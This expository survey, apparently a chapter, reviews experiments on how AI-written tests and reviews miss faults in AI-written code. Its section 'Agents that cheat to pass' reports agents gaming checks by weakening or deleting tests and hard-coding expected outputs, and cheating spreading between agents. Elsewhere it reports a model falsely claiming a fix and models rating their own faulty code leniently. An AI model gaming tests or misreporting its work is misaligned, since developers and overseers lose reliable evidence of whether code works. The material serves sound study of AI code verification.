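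Separately written versions are more useful for finding disagreements to investigate than for deciding the correct output by vote. Suppose the author's program is one of the 18 with the circle fault, and two others are chosen at random from the remaining 47. In a vote, the fault survives if either of the others shares it, a 60 percent chance. If a person investigates every disagreement, the fault goes unnoticed only if both share it, a 13 percent chance. With just one extra version, the two programs would disagree in 64 percent of cases. These figures rest on the same inference about the 18 programs and describe one fault, but the advantage of comparing over voting does not depend on the exact numbers.

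Comparison also needs enough inputs. A fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has an 8 percent chance of showing up in 200 random tests and a 95 percent chance in about 7,000. The programs supply the expected results, so nobody has to work them out, but someone has to decide which program is right when they differ.

Choosing a second model to check the first involves a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. The averages that Hossain and colleagues report for judging pairs of responses allow a rough estimate. Another leading model, right 92 percent of the time, would expose about 40 percent of the first model's errors, and half of all disagreements would be real errors by the first model. A small model that is right 66 percent of the time would expose about 55 percent of the errors, because its errors are so different. But only about one disagreement in eight would be a real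 error by the first model, and a person who investigates seven false alarms for every real error may soon stop.

In the shop, two models could each write the delivery function from the owner's two sentences, and a script could compare the fees for every total from 0.00 to 100.00 euros. If only one model writes the wrong fee for small orders, the comparison will show it. If both misread "over 50 euros" as "50 euros or more", the fees will match for all 10,001 totals. The comparison might be most useful for discount vouchers, which the rule doesn't cover, because a difference between the two programs would prompt someone to ask the owner about them.

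## Experiments on AI that writes tests for its own code

A coding agent can write tests for a program instead of writing a second version of it. If it writes the tests in the same session as the program, its context already contains the program. Experiments have found that having a faulty program in the context leads models to write tests that the program passes despite its fault. Models that see only the task description write tests that catch more faults, but these tests still miss most hard-to-detect faults and often reject correct programs.

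### Tests written with and without the faulty code

Konstantinou and colleagues measured the effect with five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.3 (70B). The tasks came from three public collections of Python exercises: HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP (974) and BigCodeBench (1,140). Each task has a written description, a correct reference solution and a set of reference tests.

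The experimenters wanted faults that models really produce, so they planted none. They collected them in four steps:

1. Each model wrote ten programs for every task, with a setting that made the attempts vary.
2. The experimenters ran the programs on the reference tests and kept those that returned a wrong output. They dropped programs that crashed.
3. They also dropped programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, because those faults were too easy to find.
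4. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

The models then wrote tests in two workflows. In the same-session workflow, the experimenters asked for the program, inserted the chosen faulty program as the model's reply, and then asked for tests. In the other, a fresh session contained only the task description. Models could repair tests that did not run, but received no hint about which expected values were wrong.

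A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. Without the second condition, incorrect tests would also count. For example, a test that wrongly expects delivery to cost 7 euros would fail on both the shop's faulty function and a correct one.

Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14 percent of the faults, and tests written in a fresh session detected about 25 percent. The difference was statistically significant for all five models.

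| Model | Extra faults detected in a fresh session (percentage points) | Line coverage, fresh session (%) | Line coverage, same session (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.6 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.8 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.7 | 98.1 | 96.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.6 | 96.6 | 95.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 7.9 | 95.7 | 96.0 |

Coverage was 95 to 99 percent in both workflows, so monitoring it would not reveal the loss in fault detection. For two of the models, coverage was slightly higher in the workflow that detected fewer faults. The number of tests would not reveal the loss either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,727 tests in the same-session workflow and 4,374 in the fresh one.

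### How the fault gets into the expected value

For the shop's delivery function, the error can spread from the code to the test like this:

1. The context contains the owner's rule and a function that says `total >= 50`.
2. The model starts a test and chooses an input. It may well choose 50, because that number appears in both the rule and the code.
3. It then needs an expected fee. The phrase "over 50 euros" takes some interpreting, while the code gives a definite answer for 50, which is 0.
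4. It writes 0 as the expected fee. The test passes, and the pass goes into the context as apparent confirmation.

Konstantinou and colleagues found evidence that the problem lies in the third step, checking the output. They also counted how often a test's input made the faulty program and the reference solution behave differently, regardless of the output the test expected. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest such differences, yet they detected the most faults. The other tests triggered the faulty behaviour, but their expected outputs matched it, so they passed.

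A related comparison used a fresh session every time and varied only the material given to the model. Adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Then removing the description, so that the model had only the code, lowered detection by another 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. The models therefore made little use of the description when they also had the code.

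Asking the models to reason more carefully did not help. The experimenters had them summarise the code first, think through the expected behaviour step by step, or question and correct their draft tests, but detection stayed 13 to 16 points below that of tests written from the description alone. All three techniques left the faulty code in the context, so an accurate summary of the delivery function, for example, would still state that a 50-euro order ships free. With self-questioning, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, nearly twice as many as from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults.

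On the MBPP tasks, the result held even with poor descriptions. The experimenters used three weakened versions of each description: one with details missing, one with vaguer words, and one with altered wording and layout. Tests written from these versions detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the original description together with the code.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had found the same kind of effect in 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. In their best-known result, models detected 13.5 percent of faults in real-world code when shown the corrected code but 7.1 percent when shown the faulty code, a drop of 47 percent. This result is based on only 41 tasks, because no model wrote a correct test for most of the 993 they tried. The comparison also depends on having a correct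 version of the code, which a developer with a faulty program doesn't have.

Across Huang and colleagues' three collections of exercises, tests written from the description alone detected an average of 69 percent of the faulty programs. Tests written from both the description and the faulty program detected 63 percent, and tests written from the faulty program alone detected 42 percent. The description therefore remained valuable, and seeing the code reduced detection less than in Konstantinou and colleagues' later study. The choice of faults may explain the difference. Huang and colleagues picked faulty programs at random, so many faults were probably obvious enough for the description to outweigh the code, while Konstantinou and colleagues kept only the hardest faults.

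Huang and colleagues also found that faulty code lowered the share of correct tests less when the model had written it (8.5 points) than when it came from another source (17.1 points). It is therefore hard to attribute the bias to authorship itself. In the newer study, too, faulty code had about the same effect when the experimenters supplied it in a fresh session (an average drop of 13.2 points) as when it appeared in the conversation as the model's own answer (12.7). A colleague who pastes the developer's code into a new session and asks for tests should therefore expect much the same bias as the developer would get.

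*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compared tests that models wrote from faulty and from corrected code. Only about 3 percent of the tests written from faulty code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Konstantinou and colleagues did not try having models write tests from the specification before reading the code, the order that helped students in the 1990 self-check experiment.

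### What a fresh session still misses

Tests written in the same session as the code missed about 86 percent of the faults. Writing them in a fresh session, without the code in the context, reduced this to 75 percent, so it caught roughly one in eight of the faults that the same-session tests missed.

The 75 percent figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary faults, because the experimenters chose faults that few reference tests expose. The models were also small or old by late-2026 standards, and every task was a single function. Most importantly for a developer choosing a setup, the experiment always used the same model for the fresh session, so it did not test whether a different model would have caught more.

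*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) likewise leaves open whether a separate context is enough or the tester also needs to be a different model.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) provides some evidence from stronger models and real software repositories. Four models wrote sets of tests from a specification alone. The researchers ran each set on the correct program written by people and on incorrect programs that the same model had written for the same request. A good set would accept the human program and reject the model's incorrect ones.

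| Model | Test sets that did not accept the correct human program (%) | Test sets that rejected the model's own wrong program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 44 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 65 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6 | 70 | 51 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58 | 84 |

Tests written by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 rejected correct human programs more often than each model's own incorrect programs, although the model had not seen either program when it wrote the tests. Misreading the specification in the same way when writing the tests and the program would produce this pattern. The pattern could also arise when a specification leaves a name or format open, because a model's tests may require the choice it usually makes, which its own programs follow and the human program does not.

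The figures in the right-hand column are also imprecise, because for each model they cover only the 7 to 20 repositories where it had written something wrong. For Fable 5, the plausible range is 1 to 29 percent. The figures in the left-hand column are more precise, and they show a serious problem by themselves. A developer who gets a failing test from such a set can't assume that the program is at fault.

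### Testers who know rules that the author did not

A tester can do much better with information that the program's author lacked. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, gave models short requests for small functions, such as one that limits a number to a given range. The requests left out awkward cases, such as a range whose lower end is above its upper end. The models wrote 48 programs for eight such tasks, and 30 were faulty.

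One fixed model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote tests without seeing any of the code. The researchers varied what it received.

| What the tester received | Faulty programs detected, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The short request | 0 |
| The request, and an instruction to plan the tests first | 2 |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The request, and an instruction to try invalid and extreme inputs | 18 |
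| The full specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The request, with many random inputs and general properties to check | 28 |
| The full specification as a list of rules, with one test for each | 30 |

The content of the specification mattered far more than its layout or the number of tests, and it also helped with repairing faults after they were detected. Testers told to try extreme inputs caught 18 faulty programs, but their failing tests led to a complete repair of only 11. The list of rules led to a complete repair of all 30.

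These results provide little evidence about the effect of separating the tester from the author, because none of the testers saw the code. They measure the value of knowing more than the author. Many of the faults violated rules that the model that wrote the program had never received, and giving it the same list of rules might have prevented them. A human tester who has talked to the customer may have a similar advantage over the developer, and that advantage also disappears if the developer talks to the customer.

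The advantage depends on the list of rules. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input, the number of faulty programs detected fell from 30 to 6. When they added a false rule that described the faulty behavior as correct, the tests still detected all 30, but 15 of 87 tests had wrong expected values. On eight tasks whose only difficulty was the algorithm, none of the 45 valid programs was faulty, so the tests had nothing to detect. The advantage also disappeared on the HumanEval+ exercises.

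The researchers also counted false alarms, where tests rejected a correct program. On three trickier tasks, the list of rules produced none, while the instruction to try extreme inputs produced a rate of 33 percent. That rate came entirely from tests of one function, which turned positive whole numbers into spreadsheet column names. In all three sessions, the tester tried 0 and expected an error, but the reference solution returned an empty text. In Salman's experiment in Oulu, a test of 0 would have counted as going beyond the specification, and students wrote too few tests of that kind. Such a test is useful if someone can ask the customer how the function should handle 0. Otherwise it is a false alarm, and an agent in an automatic loop will change the program to satisfy it.

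The problem was larger with functions from Python's standard library, where the real library determined the right answer. The tester without the rules rejected correct code 68 percent of the time on these functions.

### More tests with the same blind spots

Even a large set of AI-written tests can miss many errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,840 programming-contest problems, each with about 37 wrong programs that people had submitted. Three models wrote 50 tests per problem. The tests often caught fewer than 60 percent of the wrong programs, and they caught all of them for fewer than one problem in ten.

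Ma and colleagues then removed the problem of wrong expected values by taking every expected output from a correct program, so that only the choice of inputs could fail. Detection rose with the number of tests at first and then levelled off well below 100 percent. They explain the ceiling with the formula that Kohli used for the number of independent votes among similar models. If each test has a probability p of exposing a fault, and ρ is the average correlation between tests, then even an unlimited number of tests detects only about

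1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

If each test has a 10 percent chance of exposing the fault, fifty independent tests would expose it 99.5 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.1 between tests, the chance of exposing it would not exceed about 65 percent, however many tests were run.

The researchers also mapped the errors in programs written by AI and by people. The models' errors clustered tightly, while human errors were spread widely. Tests built from AI output missed human errors much more often, which matters for projects where both people and agents write code. AI-made tests can also miss errors in AI-written programs. The models' solutions passed the models' own tests easily but did substantially worse on official contest tests. Ma and colleagues took AI-written programs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark with AI-generated tests, and submitted them to the contest site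 LeetCode, which found errors in 20 percent of the programs for medium problems and 40 percent of those for hard ones.

Tests that drew on people's correct and incorrect programs did better, detecting about 91 percent of the wrong submissions, but they caught every known wrong submission for only about a third of the problems.

A developer at the start of a project has no correct program from which to take expected outputs. In *Consistency Meets Verification*, Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026) tried to have AI models write tests without one. When three models wrote tests in the ordinary way, 35 to 70 percent of the tests were valid, meaning that a correct program would pass them. In a sample of 100 invalid tests, the most common cause was expecting behaviour that nobody had requested (28 percent). Another 27 percent came from misunderstanding the described logic or its edge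 cases.

Their method relies on agreement. The model first writes the inputs for each test, then fills in the expected value several times, and the commonest answer wins. Separately, it writes several candidate programs and checks each by questioning it. The method then runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group receives a score:

score = number of tests passed × √(number of programs in the group)

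The method uses a program from the highest-scoring group in place of the missing correct solution and discards every test that the program fails. This raised the share of valid tests to between 84 and 91 percent.

As with voting among programs, agreement can make a shared misreading worse. Suppose a model writes ten delivery functions and ten tests. Six of the functions wrongly treat 50 euros as "over 50 euros", and one of the tests correctly expects a fee of 5 at 50 euros. The six wrong functions pass nine tests and score 9 × √6, or about 22. The four correct functions pass all ten and score 10 × √4, or 20. The method therefore adopts a wrong function as its reference and discards the only test that would have caught the error.

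Taherkhani and colleagues measured the tests' validity, their coverage and, through mutation testing, how many small planted faults they caught. Discarding tests left the mutation score unchanged or lowered it by up to two points. So the filtered tests raised far fewer false alarms, but there is no sign that they found more faults.

### Stronger agents repairing real software

Results from short exercises may not apply to agents that explore a large program, run it and revise their work. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 attempts to fix problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues in open-source Python projects. The benchmark runs its own tests on each finished fix to check whether it solved the issue.

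Models that wrote tests more often did not solve more issues. GPT-5.2 created new test files in 2.4 percent of its attempts and solved 71.8 percent of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent. Because the models also differ in other ways, the researchers changed the instructions for four models and compared each model's results under the different instructions.

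| Model | Change in instructions | Issues solved before | Issues solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Kimi K2 Thinking also used 49 percent less input text when it was forbidden to write tests. But the result does not establish that the tests were useless. Both models that had to stop writing them solved slightly fewer issues, and for Kimi K2 Thinking the data are compatible with a true loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. Agents in every condition could still run the project's existing human-written tests.

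The contents of the test files help explain the small effect. In all five models with enough test files to analyse, commands that only print a value outnumbered commands that check one. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was about four to one. The agents were using the files largely to see what the program did. That can help with a repair, but the agent still has to judge whether the printed value is right, using the same understanding that produced the code.

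Tests seem to help more when they start from evidence of a failure. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes a system that writes tests to reproduce the reported problem and uses the results to guide the repair. The system solved more issues than simpler agents in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, though on SWE-bench Verified it cost 43 cents per issue instead of 23. A bug report gives the agent information about the program that it does not get from reading the code, but the comparison cannot separate the benefit of that information from the effects of the extra diagnosis and spending.

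Benchmark scores also don't fully measure the value of tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an audit that strengthened the tests in the original SWE-bench and found 345 fixes that the benchmark had wrongly accepted. An agent whose own tests exposed a faulty fix like these would not have scored any higher. Tests can also help later by catching changes that break working code, which is why Huang and colleagues recommend AI-written tests mainly for mature code.

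### Agents that cheat to pass

The faults discussed so far can occur without bad intention. An agent that misreads the rule and writes a test to match its misreading has followed its instructions as it understood them. In reward hacking, by contrast, an agent gets a passing result by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. If a test wrongly expects a delivery fee of 5 euros on an 80-euro order, an agent can add a line that returns 5 whenever the total is exactly 80. It can also delete the test or weaken it until it accepts any result.

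Recent audits suggest that this is rare for most agents in ordinary programming tasks. *TensorBench* (2026) used two AI models to check every run by seven agents for weakened tests, tests that pass whatever the program does, tests that don't exercise the requested feature, and fixes that contain no real work. Five agents had rates of 1.5 percent or less. Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1 had higher rates, and the paper treats their scores as loose upper limits on their real performance.

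*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found no confirmed cases of the most damaging kind of test tampering. Four coding agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as the tasks required, but none added a marker that skips a test, and no program passed the agent's version of the tests while failing the original ones. In a more innocent failure, one agent reported that its single test passed, but its program failed all three hidden tests.

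Other audits report much higher figures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites an audit of 2,385 recorded runs on 15 benchmarks that found "exposures or reward hacking" in 67 percent of the runs on one benchmark. That figure includes exposures as well as actual cheating, so it is not a rate of cheating.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on what they can see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each programming problem included a faulty test that a correct program could not pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the test as faulty.

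Seven percent of agents using the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated when working alone. When a sentence in the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Many ordinary setups give agents a similar message, including the loop in Anthropic's guide that continues until the check passes.

Agents also copied one another. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent after seeing only honest work. Some agents copied cheats even when a reviewer had caught them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate helped much more if it came before the cheat was accepted. After the same warning,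 20 percent of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, and 82 percent if it had marked the cheat as accepted.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every other commercial model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one.

Starting a fresh session also reduced cheating. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent.

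Vaid's percentages apply to an unusual situation, because honest work could never pass and the researcher had planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But a separate AI tester can also write tests that honest work cannot pass, by accident. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, 44 to 70 percent of the test sets rejected a correct program written by people. An agent told to work until such tests pass has to report that the tests are wrong, break a correct program or cheat. Hiding the tests prevents the agent from writing special cases for them, but does not correct their expected values.

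## Experiments on the review of AI-written code by models and by people

Reviewers read a program instead of running tests on it, so they can notice faults that no test triggers, but they still have to know what the program should do. Models rate faulty code more generously when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier work. A fresh session avoids that leniency, but not the mistakes the model would make about anyone's code. The evidence on people is less direct. In one study, human inspectors rejected many AI-written patches that had passed the projects' own tests, but the inspectors had a correct solution to compare them with.

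### Models that rate their own code

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models judge their own work leniently. They varied where a piece of work appeared in the conversation. In the code correctness task, a model wrote a patch, a small change to fix a real issue from SWE-bench, and rated its correctness from 0 to 10. The researchers ran tests to determine which patches were correct. They then measured how well the ratings separated correct patches from faulty ones, as the chance that a correct patch was rated higher.

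| Where the model rated its patch | Chance that a correct patch outranked a faulty one |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation, with the patch in a user's message | 0.99 |
| In the turn after the one in which it wrote the patch | 0.92 |
| In the same reply as the patch | 0.89 |

When GPT-5 rated its own code, its ratings rose more for faulty patches than for correct ones. In another task, the researchers planted comments that encouraged models to write insecure code. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve the resulting patch if the conversation implied that they had written it.

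Explicitly telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and a larger reasoning budget did not consistently help. The bias was much weaker or absent when the conversation presented work by a person or another model as the model's own. A team that tests an AI reviewer on stock examples may therefore overestimate how well the reviewer will assess code it wrote earlier in the same session.

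### Favouritism and shared ignorance

A model might approve its own faulty delivery function because it favours its own work, or because it misreads "over 50 euros" as including 50. A model that misreads the phrase would also approve the same mistake in someone else's code. Khullar and colleagues' comparison isolates the favouritism, because a misreading would raise the rating wherever the code appeared.

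Comparing the scores a model gives itself with those it gives others cannot separate the two explanations. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) adds that a good model may deserve its higher scores, so it compares a model's score for its own answer with a separate "gold" judgment of the same answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that much of the preference strong models have for their own answers is justified, because the answers are better. Unjustified preference persisted particularly on questions the model had answered badly, which looks more like not knowing the right answer than favouring its own work. Longer reasoning reduced this preference, perhaps because it sometimes leads the model to the answer it first got wrong.

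A model might also favour its own work because it recognises the phrasing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed this cue by having ten models judge sets of story constraints selected from a shared pool. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Khullar and colleagues found that such statements had almost no effect on judgements of patches. Labels may matter more for story constraints because a choice of constraints has no right answer, whereas a patch either works or doesn't.

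Models sometimes leave faults in their code that they can recognise on review. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 of their own programs for security problems. A mathematical solver had proved all 89 vulnerable to attack, and the models recognised 70 of them as vulnerable. This suggests that they had the knowledge to spot most of the vulnerabilities but had not used it while writing. However, the test included no secure programs, so a model that called every program insecure would have scored 100 percent.

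### A fresh session or a different model

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in the original session with reviews in a new one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each. The same model reviewed them in four ways.

| Kind of review | Planted errors found (%) | Findings that matched a planted error (%) |
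|---|---|---|
| One review in the original session | 28.3 | 26.2 |
| A second review in the original session | 22.7 | 21.0 |
| Fresh session with the work only | 27.1 | 31.5 |
| Fresh session with the work and the original request | 21.8 | 27.4 |

On a score that combines both columns, reviewing only the work, in a fresh session, was significantly better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review. The first version of the paper also reported an advantage over the single review, but Song withdrew that claim after excluding one run whose records might not have been genuine model output. The advantage would have been significant with that run included, so it remains unclear whether the fresh session is better than a single review. The experiment was also a weak test of whether models are more lenient towards their own errors, because the original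 sessions had not made the planted errors, and Khullar and colleagues found the most leniency towards mistakes a model had really made.

In a follow-up study, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the same material. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude found 64. But on the 29 pieces that allowed the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which was not a significant difference. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer than Claude rather than because it was a different model.

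The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 54 misses (94 × 86 ÷ 150), but they shared 65. The covariance between their misses was therefore about +0.07, whereas it was negative for the checkers and testers on Program 2 of the railway-signalling experiment.

On the code modules alone, Claude in a fresh session found 37 percent of the planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 40 percent. Claude raised fewer false alarms, with 47 percent of its findings matching a planted error, compared to 36 percent for GPT-5.4. The automatic matcher that scored the findings counted real faults that had not been planted as false alarms, so both models were probably more precise than these figures suggest.

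*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether review improved the finished program. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems, then reviewed their own solutions and each other's. Reviewers saw the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and had to return a final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Faulty programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
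|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired no more of the ten faulty ones than Claude did, and it broke 13 correct ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, it repaired 21 of 33 faulty programs, while Claude repaired 26. These results fit the rule that a reviewer helps to the extent that it is better at the task than the writer. With only two models, the experiment can't separate the effect of using a stronger reviewer from the effect of using a different model. It does show that using a different model as reviewer doesn't always improve the results. Claude working alone also solved more problems than any pair in which GPT-5.5 wrote the first draft.

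The instructions probably made the damage worse, because a reviewer that has to return a whole program can replace a working solution with a broken one, as GPT-5.5 did when it swapped a correct method of finding medians for a faulty one. Comments alone leave the draft intact until somebody acts on them.

### Decisions that a fresh reviewer never heard

A model reviewing a design in a fresh session can't defend decisions from the earlier conversation, but it also can't check whether the design follows them. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, measured this loss on 47 software design documents, using scripted conversations in which a developer and an AI agreed on the details. In one example, they agreed that unanswered chat commands expire after 60 seconds, but the design specifies five minutes, which a reader who sees only the design has no reason to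 question.

Every reviewer was a fresh session of the same Claude Opus model, and some also received the conversation.

| Planted defect | Found with the conversation (%) | Found without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The document omits a decision | 94.8 | 62.4 |
| The document contradicts an agreement recorded only in the conversation | 98.3 | 0.2 |
| The document is wrong or inconsistent on its own terms | 87.5 | 88.4 |

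The 0.2 percent results from the design, since Farrag discarded any contradiction that a reader without the conversation had flagged. Farrag did not filter the omissions this way, so they are more informative. Reviewers without the conversation found almost two-thirds of them, presumably because a gap often leaves traces in the rest of a document.

Reading the conversation did not noticeably reduce how many of the visible defects reviewers found, even though the prompt presented it as their own earlier exchange. These reviewers had not written the documents, and Khullar and colleagues also found little bias in that situation, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. A team may therefore be able to show a fresh reviewer what the customer agreed to without losing the benefit of the fresh session. However, the experiment used design documents rather than code, and other models judged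 whether each review had found a defect.

Adding more roles did not help. Without the conversation, a five-stage review process from Google found 45 percent of all the planted defects in about nine minutes, while a single reviewer found 50 percent in under two minutes.

### Correct programs that reviewers reject

A reviewer that rejects every program misses no faults, so false alarms matter as much as detected faults when judging a reviewer. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix. Some models invented a requirement or treated slow code as incorrect. Others reported a boundary error in a correct comparison, for example by claiming that `<` should be `≤`. In the shop example, such a reviewer would object to a correct `total > 50`.

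Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and found far fewer false alarms. When reviewers had to give an explanation and a fix, the original models rejected an average of 60.7 percent of the programs labelled correct, while the newer models rejected 20.3 percent under the same scoring. Many of those labels were wrong. Some tests in one of the original collections defined their checks but never ran them, so a faulty program could pass. Farrag then looked for counterexamples to the remaining "correct" programs that reviewers had rejected, and found that 79 programs that had passed an earlier audit were faulty. With corrected labels, the reviewers rejected 3.7 percent of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 5.9 percent when they also gave an explanation and a fix. They accepted about 1 percent of the faulty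 programs either way.

When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose 10 of 100 programs are faulty and reviewers explain the faults they report and propose fixes. They will reject nearly all 10 faulty programs and about 5 of the 90 correct ones, so roughly a third of the rejections are mistaken. If 1 program in 100 is faulty, they will reject it and about 6 correct ones. The explanation and proposed fix help a developer tell correct rejections from mistaken ones. When the reviewers correctly rejected a faulty program, their fix passed the task's tests 93 percent of the time, or 85 percent where the strictest tests were available.

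These rates come from short Python and Java exercises, mostly from well-known public collections that the models may have seen in training. The faulty versions were variants of known solutions, not programs that the reviewers had written. Earlier work on less familiar material found much worse results. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), eight models judged 2,686 Java and Python functions written by the same models or by people. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge, yet it accepted half of the wrong functions. It is an old model, and newer ones are probably better, but the tasks differ too much to show by how much. Farrag also cites RTLReview-Bench, in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs and rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones. The choice of reviewer can therefore matter more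 than the wording of the request.

### Wrong patches that passed the projects' tests

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared which code changes pass tests with which ones human readers accept. They used 212 past changes to eight open-source projects, including FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, and the encryption library wolfSSL. The changes were small, with a median of 4 lines for a bug fix and 15 for a new feature. For each change, three models received the old file and the developers' description, then wrote their own version.

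The researchers ran the projects' own tests on the patches, and two doctoral students independently inspected every patch. The students compared each patch with the human solution and traced how it would handle the inputs that had triggered the bug. GPT-4o's patches passed in 124 of the 143 cases (87 percent) where the tests could run. The students judged only 69 of its 212 patches (33 percent) correct.

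Those percentages cover different sets of patches, but each project's totals give a minimum number of wrong patches that passed. In FFmpeg, 56 patches passed, but the students accepted only 10 in the whole project, so at least 46 of the 56 must have been wrong.

| Project | GPT-4o patches that passed the tests | GPT-4o patches judged correct | Wrong patches that passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
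| FFmpeg | 56 | 10 | 46 |
| wolfSSL | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Collections-C | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| jansson | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| libhl | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Bison | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| packcc | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 124 | 60 | 69 |

More than half of the patches that passed were wrong. (The eighth project, Vsftpd, has no test suite.) The model had not written these tests, so its misreadings did not affect them. They missed the faults because developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it, and the old tests pass whether or not the bug is still there. GPT-4o returned 15 of the 212 functions unchanged, and in one of those cases it stated confidently that it had fixed the bug. A person who read that summary and saw the tests pass would have had no reason to doubt it.

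The students made mistakes too. They accepted ten of GPT-4o's patches for Bison, a parser generator. Only five Bison patches passed the tests, and four more had no tests to run, so at least one accepted patch had failed the tests or had not compiled. As in the signalling experiment, reading the code and running it each caught problems that the other missed.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models were small enough to run on a laptop, so current models would probably produce fewer wrong patches. But a stronger model would not write the missing tests unless somebody asked for them. The students' success is a generous estimate of what human review can do, because they knew that each patch might be wrong and, unlike ordinary reviewers, had the correct solution beside it.

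### How well people check generated code

Asking developers what they think of AI-written code is easier than measuring which faults they catch. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) had three models write programs that reconstruct the evolutionary tree of a set of species from their DNA. Volunteers read one program from each model and rated 14 statements, such as that the names were clear or that the code would be easy to modify.

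The programs the volunteers read would have suited a study of fault detection because they had known faults. Each of the three models had made three attempts, and none of the nine programs passed more than five of the seven tests. Some compared a species with itself, for example. An automatic quality tool still gave all nine its top grade for reliability. The volunteers' ratings of names, comments and ease of use cannot show whether they noticed any faults, because readable code can still calculate the wrong distances.

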